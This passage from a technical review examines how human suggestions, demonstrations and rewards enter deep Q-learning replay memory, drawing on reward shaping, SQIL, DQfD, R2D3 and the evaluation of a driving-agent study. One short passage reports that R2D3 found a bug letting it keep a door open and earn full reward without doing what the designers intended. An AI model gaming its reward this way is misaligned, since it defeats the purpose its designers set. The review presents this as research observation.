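because all the potentials in between cancel. If every final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and this is the same for every policy. A loop may include individual steps that pay, but it cannot increase the total.

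Klassen's proof subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the consistency condition on Q-values that underlies Q-learning. This gives the same condition for the task with the extra reward, where the correct values are Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The values of all actions in a state fall by the same amount, so their order stays the same. In the bicycle example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the line add 3 to the reward for each move forward and subtract 3 for each move back, so going forward and then back still gives a total reward of −2.

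Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) states in full. For any extra reward not derived from a potential, there is an environment where every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is suboptimal without it. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that people often overinterpret this result. Bonuses that don't come from a potential can be harmless in a particular environment, but only potential-based bonuses are safe in every environment.

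A plain bonus for a suggestion does not have the required form. If Chen and Hickey's memory stores the suggested left turn with the image that followed going forward, the entries for left and forward have the same s and the same s′. Any potential would give both entries the same extra reward, because the formula depends only on s and s′, but the bonus gives left 2.5 and forward nothing.

Carrying out the suggestion would give the action "left" its own next state but would not solve the problem. Under potential-based shaping, with γ = 0.9 and a potential of zero at the junction, a potential of 2.78 in the side street would produce the bonus of 2.5. The car would then lose 2.78 on leaving the side street, unless it moved to another state with a potential. The trainer's key press adds the reward for entering the side street, but nobody enters the deduction for leaving it.

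A trainer who rated places instead of actions would fit the formula better, because a rating of a place can serve directly as its potential. Klassen notes that the most useful potential is the true value of each state. The shaped value of every state is then zero, which makes learning easy.

Later researchers extended the method to advice about actions by letting the potential depend on the action as well. As *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains, the learned values are then too low by Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. The agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it compares the values, and a deep Q-network that simply takes the highest output would choose wrongly. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced a way to convert any extra reward into a changing, action-dependent potential. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*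 (2025), Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this conversion can still alter the best policy.

Replay memory causes a further problem if the potential changes during training, as it would when a trainer keeps revising the ratings. The guarantee still holds if each transition uses the first state's potential at the time the agent left it and the next state's potential at the time the agent arrived. Bahrpeyma warns against recalculating only one of them when the transition is replayed, because the terms then no longer cancel. Recalculating both from the current potential is consistent at that moment, but the network's targets change whenever the trainer changes a rating.

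The theorem concerns which policy is best, not how quickly or reliably a network will find it. For Q-learning with a table, Wiewiora proved in 2003 that adding a fixed potential has the same effect on learning as setting the initial value of every action in state s to Φ(s). The potential therefore acts as an initial estimate, which experience gradually replaces. This equivalence holds less exactly for deep networks. Bahrpeyma reports that Müller and Kudenko found that adding a constant to the potential improved learning in deep networks, although in theory it should make no difference.

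### When the raised reward is the only reward

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) uses an extreme form of the raised reward. The method, soft Q imitation learning, fills the memory with an expert's demonstrations and ignores the environment's reward. It gives every demonstrated step a reward of 1 and every step the agent takes itself a reward of 0. Each training batch takes half its transitions from the demonstrations and half from the agent. The agent uses soft Q-learning, which favours actions with higher values but keeps some randomness.

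With these rewards, the agent can only learn to imitate. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, trains a network to predict the expert's action in each state without accounting for the action's consequences. A driving agent trained this way doesn't learn how to get back to the demonstrated route after straying from it. In SQIL, bootstrapping carries value from the demonstrated steps to states from which the agent can reach them, so when the car has left the route, actions that lead back to it have higher values.

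Reddy and colleagues derived a formal link between SQIL and behavioural cloning. They added a penalty to behavioural cloning that keeps the rewards implied by the Q-values small, where the implied reward is the value of an action minus the discounted value of the next state. Training with this penalty updates the weights in nearly the same direction as SQIL, and the remaining difference is a term that lowers the value of the starting state. The derivation assumes no discounting and a single starting state for all the demonstrations.

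The experiments tested whether the agents could handle starting positions that the demonstrations did not cover. In Car Racing, the researchers turned the car 90 degrees so it started facing off the track. In Lunar Lander, they started the spacecraft somewhere new. They compared SQIL with behavioural cloning and with GAIL, a method that trains a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's and computes the reward from that network's output.

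| Test | SQIL | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing, usual start (average reward) | 704 | 698 | −66 | 704 |
| Car Racing, car turned 90 degrees | 375 | −45 | −97 | 480 |
| Lunar Lander, usual start (success rate) | 88% | 93% | 93% | 89% |
| Lunar Lander, new start | 89% | 7% | 67% | 93% |

Cloning did about as well as SQIL from the usual starting states but failed from the new ones, where SQIL learned to steer the car back through the grass and onto the track. SQIL also beat cloning on three Atari games and two simulated walking and running tasks. The experts were trained networks, which supplied 20 complete demonstrations for Car Racing and 100 for Lunar Lander. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well SQIL would learn from a person who presses a few keys.

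When the researchers set γ to 0 in a further test on Lunar Lander, so that no value could spread backward, the success rate from the new start fell from 89% to 41%. It fell to 12% when the agent learned from the demonstrations alone. SQIL therefore depends heavily on the same backward spread that makes a bonus risky in Chen and Hickey's method. But in SQIL the high values lead the agent toward complete, successful runs, whereas a trainer's corrections may mark the places where the agent tends to fail.

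The effective reward in SQIL fades as the agent gets better at imitating the expert, because more of its own steps look like the demonstrations but carry a reward of 0. In the formula above, with r = 0 and h = 1, the effective reward for a demonstrated action is k/(n + k), which would approach zero under uniform sampling as n grew. Because half of every batch comes from the demonstrations, Reddy and colleagues put its floor at 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the weight on the agent's half. That is 0.5 when both halves count equally. They found that the fading did not hurt performance if they stopped training once the error had levelled off. But they set λ to 0.01 in Car Racing and to one millionth in Lunar Lander, so the reward can hardly have faded in the tests shown in the table.

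Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, analysed a close relative that gives the expert's steps 1 and the agent's steps −1. If p is how often the expert takes an action in a state and q is how often the agent does, the effective reward is

(p − q)/(p + q)

This reward is positive for steps the agent takes less often than the demonstrator, negative for steps it takes more often, and zero when the frequencies match. With SQIL's rewards of 1 and 0, a perfect imitator would still receive an average of 0.5 at every step.

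A leftover reward of this kind matters when episodes can end, because the agent gets no reward afterward. As *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) notes, rewards that are always positive encourage an agent to survive, and rewards that are always negative encourage it to finish quickly. In Reddy and colleagues' tests of GAIL, a version with only negative rewards landed the spacecraft in 98% of attempts from the new start, against 67% for a version without this bias, because landing ends the episode. In Breakout, where the player should stay alive, a version with only positive rewards beat SQIL. A trainer's bonuses also encourage survival, which suits a car that should avoid crashing but would work against one that should park and stop.

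Furuyama, Kuyoshi and Yamane (2024), in *Extrinsicaly Rewarded Soft Q Imitation Learning with Discriminator*, argued that giving good imitation a reward of 0 adds noise late in training. They instead gave the agent's own steps a reward of up to 0.5 for resembling the demonstrations. On a simulated running task with four demonstrations, their version scored about 1,608, behavioural cloning 599 and SQIL 144. With 32 demonstrations, their version and SQIL both scored above 4,600, and behavioural cloning scored about 3,350. SQIL can therefore do worse than behavioural cloning when there are few demonstrations.

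### When a suggestion changes the goal

Chen and Hickey's method lies between ordinary Q-learning and SQIL. The car still learns from the environment's reward, but the trainer's entries make it favor the suggested actions. The method comes closer to imitation as the bonus grows relative to the task's own rewards and as the trainer supplies a larger fraction of the entries.

An injected transition speeds up learning without changing the task only if its influence on the car's choices disappears once the car has enough experience of its own. For this to happen, the car has to keep trying the suggested action, so that ordinary transitions dilute the bonus, and the trainer has to add new entries less often. If injected transitions remain a constant fraction of the memory, the effective bonus also stays constant, and the network keeps learning a slightly different task.

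At ten steps a second, a suggestion would take almost 14 hours to drop out of a replay memory as large as Chen and Hickey's. In a shorter session, only dilution weakens a suggestion. Dilution has the least effect on streets the car rarely visits, so a suggestion for one of those streets can keep its full strength throughout.

A lasting bonus does not always change the policy. If the suggested action is already the best one, the bonus only increases its advantage. If it is slightly worse, the choice stays the same as long as the effective bonus is smaller than the difference between the two actions' values. But bootstrapping can also carry the bonus back to earlier states and change the choice there. Suppose two streets lead home, one worth 10 and the other 9, and the trainer correctly suggests how to take a bend in the second. If bootstrapping adds 1.5 to the value of the second street at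 the fork, the car will choose that street even though it is the worse route.

If the effective bonus is between 0 and β for every action in every state, the best policy for the altered rewards can fall short of the true best by at most β/(1 − γ). Even a policy that collected the largest bonus at every step forever could gain no more than this. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 10, compared with a return of 50 for a car that earns 0.5 per step. With the effective bonus of 0.68 from the junction example, the limit is 68, which is too large to rule anything out. The calculation also assumes that the network learns the correct values for the altered rewards, which a deep Q-network may not do.

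Chen and Hickey wanted suggestions to help the car maximise its reward function sooner and to teach it preferences that the function leaves out. A bonus meant to speed up learning should fade as the car gains experience, but one meant to teach a preference has to last, since the environment's own rewards will never support that preference. At a junction where left and right lead to the same reward, a tiny lasting bonus is enough to make the car turn left. Where right leads to a higher reward, the effective bonus for left has to exceed the difference for as long as the trainer wants the car to turn left.

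## Choosing how often the trainer's samples are replayed

How much a suggestion changes the car's behaviour depends on how often the network trains on it, and the program's sampling rule affects that frequency as much as the trainer does. Suppose a trainer makes 200 suggestions in the first three minutes of a session and then stops. With Chen and Hickey's settings, the program draws 32 entries uniformly from the memory at every fourth step, so the trainer's suggestions make up a smaller share of the entries drawn as ordinary driving fills the memory.

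| Entries in memory | Driving time at ten steps a second | Trainer share | Trainer's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3 minutes | 10% | about 3 in every batch |
| 20,000 | 33 minutes | 1% | 1 in about 3 batches |
| 500,000 | almost 14 hours | 0.04% | 1 in about 78 batches |

Most of the training on these suggestions therefore happens early. The program draws eight entries per step on average, so each entry in a memory of N entries has about an 8/N chance of being drawn at each step. As the memory grows from 2,000 to 500,000 entries, an entry present throughout is drawn about 44 times (8 × ln(250)), and half of those draws come in the first 50 minutes. A full memory normally overwrites its oldest entries first, so early suggestions are also among the first to disappear.

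A designer can accept this decline, hold the trainer's share constant by storing the suggestions in a separate memory, or choose which samples to replay based on the size of the network's errors.

### One shared memory or two

A single shared memory is the simplest arrangement. Real experience gradually outweighs the trainer's entries, which suits suggestions meant only to speed up learning. But early suggestions are replayed more often than late ones. A suggestion from the third minute is drawn more than 40 times, while one that arrives after ten hours is drawn about eight times, even if it concerns a mistake the car still makes. In a full memory, the network also trains on about 2,500 other samples between one suggestion and the next, and training on any of them can undo what it learned from the suggestion.

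The alternative is to keep the trainer's samples in a separate memory, where they are never overwritten. The designer chooses a trainer share, ρ, and the program draws that fraction of each batch from the separate memory. With ρ = 1/4, a batch of 32 contains eight of the trainer's samples, no matter how many ordinary transitions the car has stored.

A fixed share also keeps a suggestion's effect from being diluted over time. In the earlier junction example, forward is worth 0.6 more than left and the bonus is 2.5. Suppose that 3 of the 200 suggestions concern the left turn there, and that this turn makes up 1% of ordinary driving. With ρ = 1/4, suggestions for the turn supply 0.375% of all samples and ordinary records of it supply 0.75%. A third of the training on the turn then comes from the trainer, so the effective bonus is 0.83, which is enough to keep the car turning left however long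 it drives. With ρ below about 17%, the effective bonus would be less than 0.6 and the car would eventually go back to driving forward. With ρ = 1/256, the effective bonus would be only 0.015.

When the separate memory holds only a few suggestions, a fixed share also repeats them very often. If the trainer has made five, a share of 1/4 replays each of them between one and two times per batch. The network may then memorise those five images instead of learning what they have in common with other junctions.

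### How prioritised replay treats a raised reward

Prioritised replay draws a transition more often when the network's prediction for it is far from the target. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, give the standard formulas. Each transition i has a priority

p_i = |δ_i| + ε

where δ_i is the error when the program last trained on that transition, and ε is a small constant that gives even a perfectly predicted transition some chance of selection. The probability of drawing it is

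P(i) = p_i^α / Σ p_k^α

where the sum runs over the whole memory. An exponent α of 0 gives uniform sampling, and an exponent of 1 makes the probability proportional to the priority. Hester and colleagues used 0.4.

A raised reward produces a large error by design. Suppose the network has correctly learned that turning left is worth 1.4. A suggestion with a raised reward of 3 has a target of 3.9, so its error is 2.5, which equals the full bonus. With ε = 0.001 and α = 0.4, the program draws this suggestion about 23 times as often as an ordinary transition that the network predicts perfectly.

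Errors on ordinary transitions tend to shrink as the network learns, but the error on a suggestion persists, because a single value for left cannot match both 1.4 and 3.9. Prioritised replay therefore keeps replaying the suggestion even though the network has nothing more to learn from it.

This extra sampling changes the compromise between the two targets. If the memory holds n ordinary records and k suggestions for the same turn, the value Q settles where

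n(Q − 1.4)^(1+α) = k(3.9 − Q)^(1+α)

With uniform sampling (α = 0), eight ordinary left turns and two suggestions gave turning left a value of 1.90, just below the 2.0 for going forward. Raising α to 0.4 increases the value to 2.08, so the same two suggestions now make the car turn left.

Prioritised replay usually includes a correction for this. The program multiplies each update by a weight of (1/(N × P(i)))^β, which shrinks the updates for frequently drawn transitions. With β = 1 the correction is complete and the value of left returns to 1.90. Hester and colleagues started β at 0.6, which gives 1.98 in this example, and raised it to 1 during training. Without the correction, every suggestion has a stronger effect than the size of its bonus implies.

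### Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations

Hester and colleagues used prioritised replay to balance human and agent data automatically. Their method, DQfD, first trains the agent for 750,000 batches on demonstrations recorded from human play. The agent then starts playing and adds its own transitions to the memory. When the memory is full, new transitions overwrite the agent's oldest ones but never the demonstrations.

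Training on demonstrations combines four losses, which are the quantities the network tries to make small:

- **One-step Q-learning loss:** the usual squared error, in a "double" form where the current network picks the best next action and the target network supplies its value. This reduces the tendency to overestimate.
- **Ten-step loss:** the same kind of error, but the target adds up ten real rewards before it uses the network's own estimate. Value spreads back along the demonstration faster.
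- **Margin loss:** a penalty that applies unless the demonstrated action has the highest value by a set margin.
- **Weight penalty:** a small cost on large network weights, to limit memorisation of the demonstrations.

The margin loss is

J_E = max [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E)

The maximum runs over all actions a, a_E is the action the person took, and the margin l is 0 for a_E and 0.8 for every other action. Suppose the person turned left, and the network values forward at 2.0, left at 1.4 and right at 0.5. Adding the margin gives 2.8 for forward, 1.4 for left and 1.3 for right, so the loss is 2.8 − 1.4 = 1.4. The loss falls to zero once the network values left at least 0.8 higher than every other action.

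Without this loss, a network trained only on demonstrations gives unfounded values to actions missing from the data, and bootstrapping spreads those values. Ostrovski and colleagues later studied this problem in passive networks.

The margin loss needs only a state and an action, and a suggestion provides both, so a designer could apply it to suggestions without inventing a reward or a next state. However, Hester and colleagues tested it only on full demonstrations. It also pushes the network toward the person's choice even when that choice is poor.

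To make sure the agent kept seeing the demonstrations, they used a larger ε for them, 1.0 compared with 0.001 for the agent's own transitions. When both errors are close to zero, the ratio of probabilities is (1.0/0.001)^0.4, so the program draws a demonstration about 16 times as often as one of the agent's transitions. When both errors are 1, the ratio is only about 1.3. The larger ε would add little for a suggestion with a raised reward, because the bonus already makes the error large. In the junction example, it would increase the ratio from 23 to 26.

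Hester and colleagues tested the method on 42 Atari games. One person played each game between 3 and 12 times, which gave 5,574 to 75,472 transitions per game. They compared the method with a deep Q-network that had prioritised replay and other improvements of the time but no human data.

DQfD scored higher than the comparison network over the first million steps in 41 of the 42 games, and the comparison network needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. In 14 games, DQfD eventually beat the person's best attempt. It also set new records for deep reinforcement learning in 11 games, including Private Eye, where it scored about 40,900 against a previous best of 15,800. Those records are old now, but the early advantage shows how much training a small amount of human data can save.

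Part of the gain on games like Private Eye may come from the logarithmic scale that Hester and colleagues applied to rewards instead of clipping them. They used it for all the networks they trained, including the comparison network. Older methods that clipped rewards treated a reward of 10 the same as one of 25,000. On the logarithmic scale, a raised reward would also keep some of its advantage, since rewards of 0.5 and 2 would become about 0.41 and 1.10.

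The share of demonstrations that prioritised replay selected varied between games. In most of the games that Hester and colleagues plotted, the share levelled off at a value that differed from game to game. In the hardest games, such as Pitfall and Montezuma's Revenge, it rose during training, probably because the agent was reaching new screens where the demonstrations became useful. A single share is therefore unlikely to suit every task, and some tasks may need more human data later in training rather than less.

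The most relevant result for Chen and Hickey's method is Hester and colleagues' comparison of DQfD with three other methods on Montezuma's Revenge and Q-Bert. Replay buffer spiking fills the memory with demonstrations at the start and lets the agent's own transitions replace them. Human experience replay, which Hosu and Rebedea had tried before turning to checkpoints, keeps the demonstrations and mixes them into every batch. Both methods only add human data to the memory, and both did much worse than DQfD, even though they were also given prioritised replay and ten-step targets. The third method, which used a different loss to favour the person's actions, came closer. Hester and colleagues concluded that a loss favouring the person's actions is critical.

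This result is evidence against Chen and Hickey's method, which also only adds entries to the memory. But the entries in replay buffer spiking and human experience replay carried ordinary rewards, which give the network no sign that a person's action was better than the alternatives. A raised reward does give that sign, as SQIL's success with rewards of 1 and 0 shows. So the comparison doesn't establish how well raised rewards would have done on these games.

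### The case for a very small share

In *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019) found that human demonstrations can work without a margin loss if the agent trains on very little of them. Their agent, R2D3, is a recurrent deep Q-network, which can remember earlier observations. It keeps demonstrations and its own experience in two memories and applies prioritised replay to each separately, so large errors in one memory cannot reduce the sampling of the other.

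For each place in a batch, the program draws from the demonstrations with probability ρ, which can be as small as the designer likes. With batches of 32 and ρ = 1/256, a demonstration appears about once in eight batches. If the program instead reserved a fixed number of places in every batch, the smallest nonzero share would be 1 in 32.

The researchers built eight tasks in a simulated 3D world, each with a reward that random play almost never finds. In one, the agent has to find a bat, knock a ball off a stand, carry the ball to a sensor that opens a door, and pick up an apple in the next room. Colours, positions and starting points change between episodes, so copying a recorded sequence of actions does not work. Three people supplied 100 demonstrations per task.

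R2D3 learned six of the eight tasks and beat the average human score on four. The same agent without demonstrations never earned a reward on any of the eight, and neither imitation alone nor Gulcehre and colleagues' version of DQfD learned any of them.

To test the effect of the share, they trained 120 agents, using five random starts for each combination of four shares and six learnable tasks. They counted an agent as successful if it completed at least 75% of its last 25 episodes. Lower shares consistently produced more successful agents across the six tasks. A share of 1/256 was best on four tasks, and all four shares worked about equally well on the other two.

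Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that agents trained with higher shares of demonstrations may fit those demonstrations too closely and cope less well with new layouts. Their observations of early training also show why so little human data can be enough. In a block-pushing task, R2D3 moved the blocks far more than the agent without demonstrations did, long before it could solve the task. The demonstrations made useful actions look slightly more valuable, so the agent tried them more often, and its own experience then supplied most of what it needed to learn.

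A small share also lets the agent depart from what people showed it. In a task where the demonstrators stacked two blocks to hold a door open, R2D3 found a bug that kept the door open without stacking. This earned the full reward but was not what the designers wanted. If suggestions are meant to teach a preference, a share of 1/256 might be too small.

The quality and amount of human data can matter, as well as how often it is replayed. R2D3 initially failed on a task where only 54% of the demonstrations had succeeded. After the researchers added 30 more demonstrations, every agent solved it.

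### Why some methods use half human data

SQIL takes half of every batch from demonstrations, more than a hundred times the share that worked best for R2D3. HIL-SERL, a robot-learning system, also keeps a separate memory for human data. Several differences between the methods could explain why such different shares work.

SQIL's only nonzero reward is the 1 it gives to demonstrated steps. If demonstrations were replayed very rarely, the network would train almost entirely on rewards of zero. R2D3 learns from the task's own reward, so the demonstrations only have to help it find that reward for the first time.

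The length of training probably matters too. R2D3 trained for at least 10 billion steps with only 100 demonstrations per task, so a large share of human samples in each batch would have repeated the same demonstrations an enormous number of times. A real robot has far fewer steps, and human data may be most of its useful experience at the start. The variety of the task could have a similar effect. A few demonstrations cover most of what a robot will meet if it always picks up the same part from the same tray, but only a tiny fraction of what an agent meets in R2D3's changing rooms.

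Two smaller tests suggest that the share matters less on simpler tasks. *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared demonstration shares of 30%, 50% and 70% in a simple scenario and found no statistically significant difference, although the comparison between 50% and 70% came close (p = 0.065). The study did not test any share near 1/256.

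DI-engine's *R2D3*, a documentation page for a software library, reports that 1/4 worked better than 1/16 or 1/2 on the Atari game Pong. This version of R2D3 also uses DQfD's margin loss, so it is not a direct test of the original agent. The comparison used one random start for each setting, too few to separate a real difference from luck. In both tests the demonstrations came from trained agents, which usually make more consistent choices than people, so a large share of their data may do less harm.

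None of these studies varied the share together with the number of demonstrations or the length of training, so the explanations above are plausible but untested. Gulcehre and colleagues left the effect of the number of demonstrations to future work.

### Sparse corrections in language models

Recent work on language models also supports using small amounts of outside help. In *MINTRL*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics and programming problems with corrections from another model, called the judge. The model in training writes part of an answer and the judge checks it. If the judge finds a mistake, it deletes everything from that point, writes up to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and lets the model in training continue. The correction becomes part of the answer, so it is a short takeover rather than a suggestion.

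The smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged 35% on three sets of competition mathematics problems after this training, compared with 18% after standard reinforcement learning. When the researchers varied the amount of help, performance peaked when the judge wrote roughly 2–4% of the tokens. When the judge wrote much more than that, the model did worse than with no help.

Chen, Tao and colleagues explain the peak as a trade-off. A correction can lead to a right answer that the model would hardly ever have found alone, but after many corrections the answer is so unlike the model's own writing that the model can't learn from it reliably. This explanation only partly applies to a deep Q-network, which can in principle learn from any transition, however unlikely its own policy was to produce it. Their method also has no replay memory, and its judge is a program, so the 2–4% is not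 a target for a human trainer's share.

How wrong corrections are handled is more directly useful. In one example, the judge rejected a correct step and led the model to a wrong answer. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right, so the training did not reward the bad correction. Raising the reward for a suggested action does not protect against this, because the action is rewarded before anyone knows where it leads.

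The judge stopped intervening after 200 of the 500 training updates. By then the model needed less help, and the judge's mistakes could outweigh its useful corrections. The gap in reward between answers with and without help had been narrowing throughout, and a designer can use that gap to decide when to stop.

### Setting and lowering the share

In *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues (2020) lowered the share of human demonstrations in each batch as training went on. In episode k, their agent, ForgER, takes a fraction min(1, k/d) of each batch from its own experience and the rest from demonstrations, so the human share falls linearly and reaches zero at episode d. They designed ForgER for imperfect human data, including demonstrations with errors and actions that the agent cannot reproduce exactly. They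 report that it outperformed standard methods of learning from demonstrations.

A schedule for suggestions should start much lower, because a suggestion contains less reliable information than a demonstration. No one has tested such a schedule on Chen and Hickey's method, but evidence from the related methods supports the following procedure.

1. **Store suggestions separately.** Give them their own memory, with complete states, and do not overwrite them. Sample them uniformly, or apply prioritised replay within that memory only, so that raised rewards cannot crowd out ordinary driving.

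2. **Work out how often each suggestion will repeat.** With Chen and Hickey's batch settings, each of K suggestions gets about 8ρT/K draws over T steps. In 50,000 steps, or 83 minutes of driving, 200 suggestions would get about 500 draws each with a share of 1/4, 63 with 1/32 and 8 with 1/256. Over the same period, an ordinary transition in a full memory gets fewer than one draw on average. While the trainer has made only a few suggestions, keep the share low enough that none of them appears in every batch.

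3. **Try widely spaced shares.** Compare 0, 1/256, 1/32 and 1/4, with several random starts for each, and judge them by the task's own reward. R2D3's results favour starting at the low end when training is long and the surroundings vary. A short session on one fixed route may justify a larger share.

4. **Lower the share in a straight line.** If ρ₀ is the starting share, use ρ₀ × (1 − min(1, k/d)) in episode k. Starting from 1/32 with d = 400, the share is 1/64 at episode 200 and zero from episode 400. If the trainer begins to teach a new part of the route, start a new schedule for those suggestions.

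5. **Check what the car keeps.** From time to time, run the stored images through the network and count how often the suggested action has the highest value. If the count stays high as the share falls, and the task reward does not drop, the car's own experience now supports the suggestions. If the count falls, look at how often the car has tried those actions. An action with few real attempts needs more practice, so hold the share steady for longer. If the car has tried an action many times and still abandons it, the task's reward does not favour it. The trainer then has to decide whether to let the suggestion go or to keep a permanent share for it and accept a lower task reward.

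## Measuring whether suggestions speed up learning

Chen and Hickey judged their method by comparing a car that received suggestions with one that learned alone. For every episode they recorded the mean and standard deviation of the reward, the total reward, and the number of steps before the episode ended. They took a better, steadier mean as a sign of a better policy, and a rise in both total reward and steps to mean that the car had driven further down the street.

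With suggestions, the mean reward varied less, and the car collected more total reward over more steps. It also learned to turn left at a junction where the plain deep Q-network drove straight on and hit the fence across the street. Chen and Hickey attribute the largest gains, which came in three of the last four episodes, to this turn. They present the results as a chart and give no figures for the gains.

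### What the 2018 results can support

The narrower spread is weak evidence because a car that hits the same fence in every episode also has a steady mean reward, and Chen and Hickey describe no rise in the mean. Total reward and steps measure nearly the same thing. If a car earns 0.5 per step on average, an episode that lasts twice as long brings twice the total. Both figures therefore measure how long the car survived, and it survived longer mainly in the episodes where it made the turn.

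The left turn is the main result, and it shows what the car learned more than how quickly it learned. Measuring learning speed requires a level of driving that both cars reached and the number of steps each took to reach it. The plain network never learned the turn, and Chen and Hickey do not report these step counts for the driving that both cars did learn.

They also mention no repeated runs or significance tests. If the chart compares one car of each kind, the car with suggestions had a 50% chance of coming out ahead even if the suggestions did nothing. Having many episodes per car doesn't help much, because what a car happens to explore early on affects all its later episodes.

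They also do not describe a test with the trainer absent. Suggestions leave the car in control, so the trainer did not steer it through the junction. But the trainer could keep adding suggestions until the last episode, and the car may have depended on them to make the turn. Raised rewards may also have inflated the reward totals, although they could not have inflated the number of steps.

Chen and Hickey also claim in their abstract that starting the deep Q-network from a network pre-trained on human driving gave "a significant improvement in training time and performance". In the conclusion, however, they write that they were unable to include the pre-trained network. Their only results for it are a loss of 0.1 on the training data and 0.3 on the validation data, from four recordings of human driving with just over 1,500 images. These losses measure how closely the network predicted a person's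 throttle, brake and steering, so they don't show whether a deep Q-network would learn faster from that starting point.

### Differences between runs and between trainers

Two networks of the same design can learn at very different speeds because of random choices early in training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment*, Moreira, Rivas and colleagues (2020) averaged the results of ten agents per method, which makes it possible to see how far a single run can stray from the average. Each agent was a simulated robot arm with a suction gripper, and its deep Q-network took a 64 by 64 colour image of the scene as input. The arm had to sort six objects onto two side tables using four actions: grab, move left, move right and drop. Each correctly placed object gave a reward of 0.4, except the last, which gave 1, so a perfect episode totalled 3. A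 misplaced object gave a reward of −1 and ended the episode.

Every agent first filled its memory with 1,000 steps. Agents that learned alone took all of these steps at random. The others took 900 at random and then followed a trainer's advice for 100 steps in a row. Training then ran for 300 episodes. The eleven human trainers were aged 16 to 24 and generally had little experience of AI.

Agents with human trainers collected an average total reward of 589.6, 59% more than the 369.9 for agents that learned alone. Agents advised by a trained network instead of a person did slightly better, with 606.7. All the agents reached similar rewards by the end, with or without advice, so the benefit was faster learning.

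Moreira and colleagues also plotted three of the advised agents beside one that had learned alone. That agent had collected only 266.1, far below the average for its group. The three advised agents collected 111% to 137% more than it did, but only 52% to 70% more than the group average. Using one agent that happened to score low as the baseline roughly doubled the apparent benefit, and a comparison between single cars can be distorted in the same way.

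The trainers also differed in the quality of their advice. One began with wrong advice, and that trainer's agent earned less reward at the start. Another gave almost perfect advice, but the agent's reward dropped some episodes later.

Moreira and colleagues report a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹² for the difference between agents with human trainers and agents that learned alone. This overstates the certainty, because the figure matches a t-test that treats the 300 episodes of each averaged curve as separate observations, when they all come from the same ten agents. A sound test would count each agent once. The difference may well be real, given ten agents per group and a gap this wide, but the published test does not establish how likely it is to be luck.

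The experiment supports giving advice early but not raising rewards, because the memory stored the real reward with no bonus. The arm carried out every advised action, and the memory also stored the real next image. The trainer's 100 steps made up 10% of the memory when training began and a falling share after that.

### When the trainer gives rewards

A trainer's rewards are closer to Chen and Hickey's bonus, because they change the reward in the stored transition. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested such rewards in *Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Path Following of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, using a simulated vehicle whose deep Q-network chose rudder angles to follow a path. A trainer watched the vehicle and gave +0.5 or +0.8 for a good movement and −0.5 or −0.8 for a bad one. One agent learned from the trainer's rewards alone, a second from the environment's reward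 alone, and a third from the sum of the two.

The environment's reward was

R = −0.9 × |heading error| + 0.1 × 2^(2 − d/10)

where d is the distance from the path. A vehicle exactly on the path with the right heading earns 0.4, which is the maximum. A trainer's +0.8 raises this to 1.2, so the bonus is twice the best reward the environment can give.

On a straight line, both agents with a trainer reached their lowest tracking error in about 10 episodes, while the agent without one needed about 40. On a sine curve, the agent that learned from the trainer alone needed about 20 episodes, compared with 70 for the agent without a trainer. The agent that learned from both the trainer's and the environment's rewards reached its peak environment reward on the curve in about 20 episodes, compared with 80 without a trainer. After enough training, all the agents followed the path about equally well.

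A fourfold gain in speed is large, but the curves average only two trials. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how many rewards the trainer gave or how many people acted as trainer. Their method avoids two weaknesses of suggestions. The trainer scored an action that the vehicle had taken, so every transition had a true next state, and the trainer could lower a reward as well as raise it.

Late feedback can cancel this kind of gain. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) trained agents in an 8 by 8 maze and a taxi game where the agent picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. A program stood in for the human observer. In the maze, it gave +1 when the agent moved closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. The results are averages over 30 runs per setting.

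When the scores arrived immediately, adding them to the environment's reward made a deep Q-network learn faster. When 30% arrived immediately, 60% one step late and 10% two steps late, the network did about as well as one with no feedback. A single step matters in a maze because the agent may have turned a corner in the meantime. Late key presses in Chen and Hickey's program could do similar harm at a junction.

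Arakawa and colleagues got better results by keeping the two kinds of reward in separate networks. One network learns Q-values from the environment, and the other, H, learns to predict the observer's scores. To allow for delay, the program credits each score to several recent steps. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of

α_q Q(s, a) + α_h H(s, a)

Both weights start at 1. Each step multiplies the observer's weight α_h by 0.9999, so it halves about every 6,900 steps.

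This agent outperformed the plain deep Q-network, the deep Q-network with added scores, and an agent that relied on the observer alone. After the feedback stopped at 30 episodes, this agent kept improving from the environment's reward, while the agent that relied on the observer stopped improving. A real person took part only in a demonstration with a small robot car, which read the person's facial expressions as scores and misread about 15% of them. Arakawa and colleagues report that the car learned to navigate its maze well, but they do not compare it with a car that learned alone.

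### The value of keeping advice

Replay memory lets an agent use one suggestion many times. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies Based on Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this repetition contributes. In their method, D-COACH, the trainer gives a direction, such as "further left" or "less acceleration", instead of a complete action. The software shifts the agent's last action by a fixed amount in that direction, and the network learns to output the shifted action. D-COACH uses no rewards or Q-values.

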